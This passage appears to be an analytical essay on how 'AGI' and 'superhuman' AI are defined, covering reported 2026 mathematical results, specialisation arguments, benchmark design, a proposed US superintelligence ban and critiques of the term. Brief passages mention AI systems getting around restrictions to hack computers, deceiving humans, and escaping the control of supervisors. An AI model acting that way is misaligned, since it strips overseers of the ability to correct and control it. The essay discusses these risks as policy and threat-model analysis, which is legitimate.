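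Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about dangerous AI, drew the opposite lesson. He writes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Yudkowsky and Marcus agree that the methods work best where answers can be checked, but they disagree about how much of the world allows such checks. Software, chip design and much of AI research can be tested fairly quickly, while the success of a marriage or a foreign policy may take decades to judge. VentureBeat's list of November's results reflects this difference, describing the mathematics as proved but the new ideas in physics as "candidate" and "proposed".

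Marcus compares the proof with Deep Blue's victory at chess, which he considers an amazing feat that led to little else. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that a mathematician had made the same comparison, but to convey how historic the Navier–Stokes result was. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software, reads charts and holds conversations, so Marcus's comparison suits Lean and mathlib better than it suits Claude. OpenAI's October results are harder to interpret. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), Marcus complained that the company had disclosed neither its method nor its failure rate, and wrote that the new system could be a real step towards AGI or have no use outside mathematics.

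Chen and colleagues' case barely changes, because it rested on competence across many fields and they had said in advance that nobody should demand revolutionary discoveries. Those who denied that AI was intelligent because it had discovered nothing important now have a harder position to defend, and some of them have since changed the requirement. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a fellow researcher who said, less than a week after the announcement, that AI lacks real creativity because it has never posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Posing good questions is a separate ability worth testing, but almost no human has posed a question that good.

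### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that the whole debate has the wrong goal. They see people as specialists. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as walking, seeing and planning, and they seem general to themselves because they don't notice what they can't do.

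Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history. Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that even the most talented human specialists can adapt only so far. The example shows that the best humans perform far below what is possible at some tasks, but it is poor evidence about breadth of ability, because Carlsen can also cook, drive and hold a conversation, and a chess program can't.

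Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. A system with SAI could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. The definition thus covers both meanings of "superhuman". The system needn't be able to do everything at once. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure SAI by how fast a system acquires new skills, and they expect a collection of specialists to do better than one generalist. For example, they would not use the same AI to predict protein structures and do laundry.

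Learning speed is worth measuring, and it addresses the weakness in Chen and colleagues' chess comparison. But SAI has some of the faults its inventors find in AGI. They reject OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to most economically valuable work, because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks. Testing whether a system can learn to beat people at *any* human task would require at least as many. They also don't define what makes a task useful, so two researchers could agree on how fast a system learns and still disagree about whether it qualifies as SAI.

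### General intelligence, universal intelligence and the No Free Lunch theorem

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk rejected the claim that human intelligence isn't general. Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. He argued that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can carry out any calculation given enough time and memory. In his view, a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

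Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Both sides choose standards that almost guarantee their answers. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s could also carry out any calculation, so this ability can't be what makes people intelligent. Following a program is also different from discovering it. Kenny Easwaran, another philosopher who commented on Daily Nous, adds that a universal machine usually runs a program much more slowly than a machine built for it. If intelligence includes acting quickly enough, a universal machine could be less intelligent than the specialised one it imitates.

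The standard that Goldfeder and colleagues apply is too strict in a similar way. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in $2^{10}=1{,}024$ ways, so there are $2^{1024}$, or about $10^{308}$, possible rules for turning them into a yes-or-no answer. No brain or computer could ever store more than a tiny fraction of these rules. Everything is therefore "specialised" by this standard, including any future AI, so we can't use it to judge whether people are more specialised than machines.

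Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They showed, roughly, that no method of solving problems does better than any other on average across all possible problems, counted equally. Suppose a program has learned from some labelled pictures and must answer "yes" or "no" for three new ones. There are eight possible sets of correct answers. If all eight are equally likely whatever the earlier pictures showed, every strategy gets 1.5 answers right on average, so a program that learns carefully does no better than one that always answers "yes".

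The theorem assumes that each answer is "equally likely whatever the earlier pictures showed", which would make experience worthless. But animals that looked like cats yesterday still look like cats today, and a method that uses such regularities can beat guessing on a huge range of problems. The theorem implies that a learner needs some assumptions about the world, but not that those assumptions have to be narrow, or that a system that is good at proteins must be bad at laundry.

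It doesn't rule out universal intelligence either. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose 2007 definition Goldfeder and colleagues call infeasible, score an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts $1/1{,}024$ as much. The theorem requires all problems to count equally, but this formula gives simpler environments more weight. A different flaw in the definition is that nobody can calculate $K(\mu)$ in general.

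The other argument for specialists is that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy equally among more and more tasks, each task's share approaches zero. This argument is not decisive, because learning one task can help with another. A student who learns to read, for example, gets better at history and law. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that related tasks can help one another, but they also cite cases in which unrelated tasks interfere.

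The evidence so far is mixed. AlphaFold, a specialist, became the leading program for predicting protein shapes. Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, is a general-purpose model, although it had specialised tools. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that a successful generalist has probably developed specialised parts. That may be true, but if every successful generalist counts as a group of specialists, no result could prove them wrong. The choice between one large model and many small ones is an engineering question that the theorem doesn't settle.

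### Why there is no single human level

In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre gives two reasons why "human-level intelligence" has no clear meaning. People differ enormously at any given task, so there is no single level to reach. Intelligence also has many dimensions, and a machine may have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people. Even if we fixed a human level for each ability, an AI system would be far above some of those levels and well below others.

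Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no person can do. If abilities were unrelated, the chance of someone being in the top 10% at each of ten tasks would be $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion, and fewer than ten billion people are alive. Abilities are related, so some people do manage it, but their number still falls quickly as tasks are added. Full AGI is therefore more like a large team of experts than like one person. Aguirre knew of no system that met this standard. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' conclusion that models passed, because they compared models with individuals.

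We also have to decide what counts as one machine. LeCun's joke about driving applies to Claude, which proves theorems, but not to Waymo's cars, which drive themselves. We should compare one system with one person, or the combined abilities of all AI systems with those of all people, including the best surgeon and the best violinist.

Even with one system and a fixed set of tasks, the result depends on how we summarise the system's uneven scores. The scores below are invented. For simplicity, the average person scores 70 on every task and the average expert scores 90.

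| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems | 99 | 82 |
| Write software | 97 | 80 |
| Read charts | 95 | 78 |
| Draft contracts | 80 | 76 |
| Plan a wedding | 50 | 72 |
| Follow a line through a tangle | 35 | 62 |
| **Average** | **76** | **75** |
| **Minimum** | **35** | **62** |
| **Tasks above the average person** | **4** | **5** |
| **Tasks above the average expert** | **3** | **0** |

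System A has a higher average, but System B has a higher minimum. If "superhuman" means better than the average person, B has more superhuman skills. If it means better than the average expert, A has three and B has none. So a company could truthfully advertise either system as more capable.

The right summary depends on what the system is for. If each score is a percentage chance of success and a job requires all six tasks, multiplying the chances gives A about a 13% chance of completing the job and B about 17%. A's two weak skills lower its chances more than its three brilliant ones raise them. If a person takes over the wedding and the tangled line and always gets them right, A succeeds 73% of the time and B only 39%. An uneven system can therefore be a worse choice for working alone but a much better one for working with somebody who covers its weaknesses.

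## How the word "superhuman" shapes research, law and public debate

Comparisons between machines and people influence what researchers build, and in September 2026 two American legislators proposed using such a comparison to decide which AI systems are legal. Some critics think the comparisons themselves do harm because they treat being human as a matter of completing tasks.

### What tests of AI working alone encourage

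Machine-learning researchers usually call a problem solved once a system working by itself beats the human score. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this habit pushes the field towards replacing people. Developers work towards what benchmarks measure, so benchmarks that give the machine the whole task lead to systems better suited to replacing workers than to helping them. The paper cites economic research suggesting that technology can raise wages when it helps workers, but can lower the pay for their skills and widen inequality when it replaces them.

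Few benchmarks reward a model for asking what the user meant, admitting doubt or teaching the user something. The closest to direct evidence that this matters comes from a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that a person and a program can do worse together when the program is designed to be as accurate as possible on its own, because people struggle to judge when to rely on a very complex model.

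In an invented example, program A gets 90 of 100 cases right and gives no sign of which ten are wrong, so a person who accepts its answers also gets 90. Program B gets only 85 right, but it marks 20 cases as doubtful, including all 15 of its mistakes. If the person decides those 20 cases and gets 80% of them right, the pair scores 80 + 16, or 96, though a leaderboard would still rank A first.

This supports testing people and systems together. It doesn't show that benchmarks have steered the industry towards replacing people, an effect Kulveit and colleagues argue for but don't measure. A company that wants to cut its wage bill would pay for automation regardless of what leaderboards ranked. One figure Kulveit and colleagues cite is weak evidence against their claim. In Anthropic's index of how people use its models, the share of tasks classed as helping a person rose from 47% in 2025 to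 52% in 2026, while most benchmarks still tested models alone. The index doesn't measure how much the help was worth.

Kulveit and colleagues would keep the existing tests and add two more expensive kinds:

1. Standalone benchmarks, which screen for basic abilities quickly and cheaply.
2. Substitutes for team tests, such as simulated users, which let developers compare designs at moderate cost.
3. Trials with real participants, mainly for systems close to release.

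A driverless car needs the first kind. But it shares the road with human drivers, and staff monitor the fleet, so testing the car alone leaves out part of the system.

For a first trial, they suggest giving software developers real bugs to fix in open-source programs. Some would work alone and others with an AI, either in real time or by handing work back and forth. The AI would also work alone. The researchers would count the bugs fixed and the time taken, check whether people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions, and test each developer's skill without the AI before and after the trial.

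The AI-only group matters a great deal in trials of late-2026 systems. If the AI does better alone than with a person, the person is making the result worse, and the trial is evidence for replacing people. Team testing therefore doesn't guarantee the outcome Kulveit and colleagues want, though it would show where people still contribute.

The paper answers six objections. The most obvious is cost, since recruiting people is slow and expensive. Its answer is that laboratories could share platforms, hire crowdworkers and use simulated users for early screening, though it acknowledges that simulated users probably show too little bias, fatigue and variety. This limitation is serious because a team test should catch failures such as a tired supervisor who stops checking.

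People also vary, which makes results hard to reproduce. The proposed solution is to use the methods of psychology experiments, such as adequate samples and standard procedures, and to measure each participant's skill at working with AI. Other critics say that what counts as good collaboration is subjective, or doubt that one framework could cover every kind of collaboration. Kulveit and colleagues would combine questionnaires with countable results, such as errors caught, and use different measures for writing code with a machine and for supervising one.

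The last two objections are that this isn't "pure" AI research and that the field of human–computer interaction already does it. The reply is that collaboration raises hard technical problems of its own. Existing methods also rely on surveys and trained observers, which are impractical for a leaderboard that receives hundreds of anonymous entries.

### AGI as the field's guiding goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that people who talk about AGI seem to share a goal but mean different things by it. OpenAI's public definition refers to systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to press reports they cite, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft instead required systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A hugely popular entertainment product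 could meet the second definition without meeting the first.

Talk of AGI, they argue, worsens six problems in AI research:

- a false impression of agreement
- poorly specified experiments
- value judgements presented as technical facts
- goals that spread through luck or money instead of merit
- vague appeals to "generality" that postpone decisions about what a system is for
- the exclusion of other disciplines and of the people affected

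They recommend specific goals, many of them, and a wider group of people choosing them.

They also consider keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better, as the Google DeepMind scale tries to do, and concede that this might reduce some of the problems. But they think people adopt AGI as a goal largely out of a desire for one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals, and that the term now attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it.

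It is less clear that dropping the term would help much. Researchers also chase top scores on narrow benchmarks that have nothing to do with AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose that if the field must have a single goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings, but that is at least as open to interpretation as AGI. Their demand for specific goals is more useful, and a claim of superhuman performance already meets it if it names the task, the people, the measure, the conditions and the budget.

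### How the proposed American ban defines superintelligence

Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that "superintelligence" usually means theoretical AI that goes beyond AGI. People worried about the technology helped bring the word into legislation. A March draft of a data center bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (2026) quotes a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that doing so would be safe and the public strongly supports it.

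In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison.

The sponsors and the press have described the systems the bill would ban differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, describes them as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A statement from Sanders' office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, refers to systems that "surpass" human intelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill covers a system that "exceeds" human cognitive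 ability.

A system exactly as good as people would be illegal under the first wording and legal under the other two. The third wording is a journalist's paraphrase, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the sponsors changed their minds.

A larger problem is that none of these descriptions specifies which humans are the standard. If the standard is an ordinary person, today's leading models may already be illegal. Anyone who agrees with Chen, Belkin and colleagues that such models already have general intelligence should conclude that the models "match" the human level. If the standard is the top experts in essentially every field, as in Anthony Aguirre's definition of full AGI, the descriptions may not cover any existing system. To decide whether someone should go to prison, a court would have to settle a question that philosophers and computer scientists still dispute.

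The summary also includes systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the human level. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rule by releasing a model in a deliberately weak setup. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games showed how much the surrounding software can affect a model's performance. But the rule would also make developers responsible for what other people might build around their models.

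### Whether the ban would cover existing systems

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the Act would outlaw frontier models already in use. This argument depends on the bill's separate ban on any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", rather than on the comparison with people. The bill defines such a characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and a system with any one of them would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy.

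The first of the six is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. They also said models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another of the six. Reason cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was itself being used in research.

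This argument is strong for the most advanced models, since the sponsors themselves attribute banned traits to them. It is also consistent with Casar's assurance that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, because a program that sorts holiday photographs has none of these traits. The boundary is harder to find for systems between these extremes. Roll Call lists the capacity to deceive humans among the precursors, so a poker program that bluffs would seem to qualify unless the bill defines deception more narrowly.

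Some of the traits are easier to test than human-level intelligence. Another of Roll Call's examples is the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Researchers can measure uplift by giving one group the model and another only ordinary tools, then comparing their success rates on harmless stand-in tasks. Kulveit and colleagues point out that tests for dangerous abilities already test a person and an AI together, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk. Such a test doesn't require anyone to decide whether the model is as intelligent as a person, but lawmakers would still have to set a limit on uplift.

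A supporter of the bill could argue that loose wording keeps developers from training a model to fall just short of a published threshold, and lets the new department update its rules as the technology changes. That is reasonable for an approval system but harder to accept for a crime, because people need to know in advance what the law forbids. This is especially important here because, as Reason reports, the penalties cover reckless violations of the ban as well as deliberate ones.

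Even people who want stricter rules disagree about the ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but says the bill goes too far. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a more measured approach. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill.

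### Vallor's objection to the word

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks the word "superhuman" does damage whether or not the technology is dangerous. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she describes asking Bengio at a 2023 conference why a faster problem-solver with no empathy or capacity for self-reflection should count as superhuman. Bengio asked in return whether she didn't think her brain was a machine.

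Bengio's website defined superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor asks what counts as a task. Playing with your child is intelligent behaviour, but someone who treats it as a search for the most efficient solution is doing it wrong. Defining intelligence by tasks, and then by tasks that somebody will pay for, as OpenAI's definition of AGI does, leaves out much of what people value in themselves and each other.

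Vallor's historical example is Colossus, a British computer that broke codes faster than people could during the Second World War. If beating people at a task were enough to make a machine superhuman, superhuman machines would have existed since then. Bengio's definition avoids this problem by requiring a machine to beat people at a vast array of tasks. Vallor replies that adding more tasks helps only if a human being is nothing more than a versatile machine for completing them.

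Vallor also argues from ordinary usage. Nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning us, but Superman is superhuman because he has human qualities, including love, grief and doubt, to a greater degree. This argument is convincing for the phrase "a superhuman AI", which seems to describe a whole being. It is less convincing for "superhuman at chess", which describes only a level of performance. Vallor herself distinguishes superhuman speed or accuracy from being superhuman, so her objection mostly does not apply to claims limited to a stated task.

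Some of her supporting claims are disputable. She states as fact that AI systems have no experience of anything, which not everyone accepts, and she calls ChatGPT a mindless remixer of culture. "Remixer" is a poor description of systems that have since proved famous open conjectures. But her question about what we count as a task would remain however many theorems a machine proved.

### Whether the wording changes what people believe

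Vallor also claims that this way of talking "slowly corrodes our own self-understanding". Her evidence comes mostly from her own experience. When she tells audiences that ChatGPT is only generating expected patterns of language, she says, someone usually answers seriously, "But so are we." Such replies show that some people hold this view, but they could have got it from philosophy or neuroscience rather than from talk about superhuman AI. She also mentions that young Americans' love of reading is at its lowest in decades, but that could have many causes.

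An experiment could test part of the claim. Researchers could describe one X-ray program to three randomly chosen groups as "a superhuman AI", "more accurate than the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia", or simply "a program that detects pneumonia". They would then ask participants what else they thought the program could do and whether they would follow its advice over a doctor's. To test Vallor's concern, they would also ask how much participants valued the rest of a radiologist's work, such as talking to a frightened patient. If the first group trusted the program more widely or valued the radiologist less, the word would be responsible. Detecting the slow cultural change Vallor describes would instead require surveys over many years.

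### The case for saying it plainly

People who warn about advanced AI have a reason to keep comparing it with humans. According to Vallor, Bengio tells lawmakers that humanity risks losing control to superhuman AIs within a few years. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of current AI development.

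For such people, the comparison makes the danger clear. We can usually correct a faulty machine because we understand the situation better than it does. If a system plans and breaks into computers better than the people supervising it, they may be unable to stop it. Vallor agrees that powerful and unpredictable AI needs urgent control, but those words would also describe a badly designed chemical plant, so they leave out the danger of a system that makes its own plans.

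She is still right that the warning doesn't need the word. "Better than any security team at breaking into computer networks" is more alarming than "superhuman", and a reader can check it. People who want the opposite policy can also use the short label. Roll Call reports that in September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. He added that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Sanders uses the same word to argue for a ban.

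### Whether talk of superhuman AI is hype

Critics often dismiss such language as hype that exaggerates what AI can do or soon will. Past forecasts allow a partial test. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says that anyone who expected the leaders’ six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well.

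| What people predicted | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
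| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Part of the explanation is arithmetical. Todd had not fully appreciated that, on the trend AI was following, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects two more points at each step will predict 12% after four more steps, but if the score doubles at each step, it will reach 64%.

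Other reviews of AI forecasts are less favorable. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions. By August, five had come due and four of those had failed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

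These results are compatible because Todd and the Ledger scored different predictions. Todd mostly scored numerical forecasts, many from panels of forecasters. The Ledger picks the most prominent public claims, which are more likely to be extreme. Musk's claim also names no task or measure, so anyone grading it has to decide what it meant.

Hype about AI's effects is different from hype about its abilities. Most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd reports that they were right. Predicting in 2025 that AI would transform the economy by 2026 was therefore an exaggeration, although predicting that it would soon solve famous mathematical problems was not.

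### Why accurate forecasts don't answer Vallor

Todd's results count against anyone who rejects talk of superhuman AI because the systems are weak. Vallor objects mainly for a different reason. She writes that she realised she and Bengio disagreed about the capabilities of human beings, not those of machines. Even if AI beats everyone at a thousand tasks on the exact day forecast, that would not show that a human life consists of tasks.

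Suppose a machine could improve children's reading speed more than any parent could. That would be a good reason to use it for reading lessons, but it wouldn't show that parents who read to their children at bedtime are doing the same job badly, because most of them aren't trying to maximise reading speed. To answer Vallor, someone would have to argue that everything worth valuing in people is performance we can score, or show that calling machines superhuman doesn't change how people value one another.

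Her argument gives the forecasters no reason to expect slower progress either. A program can break into a power company's network without being able to love or grieve, and the company has to prepare for such an attack whatever people call the program.
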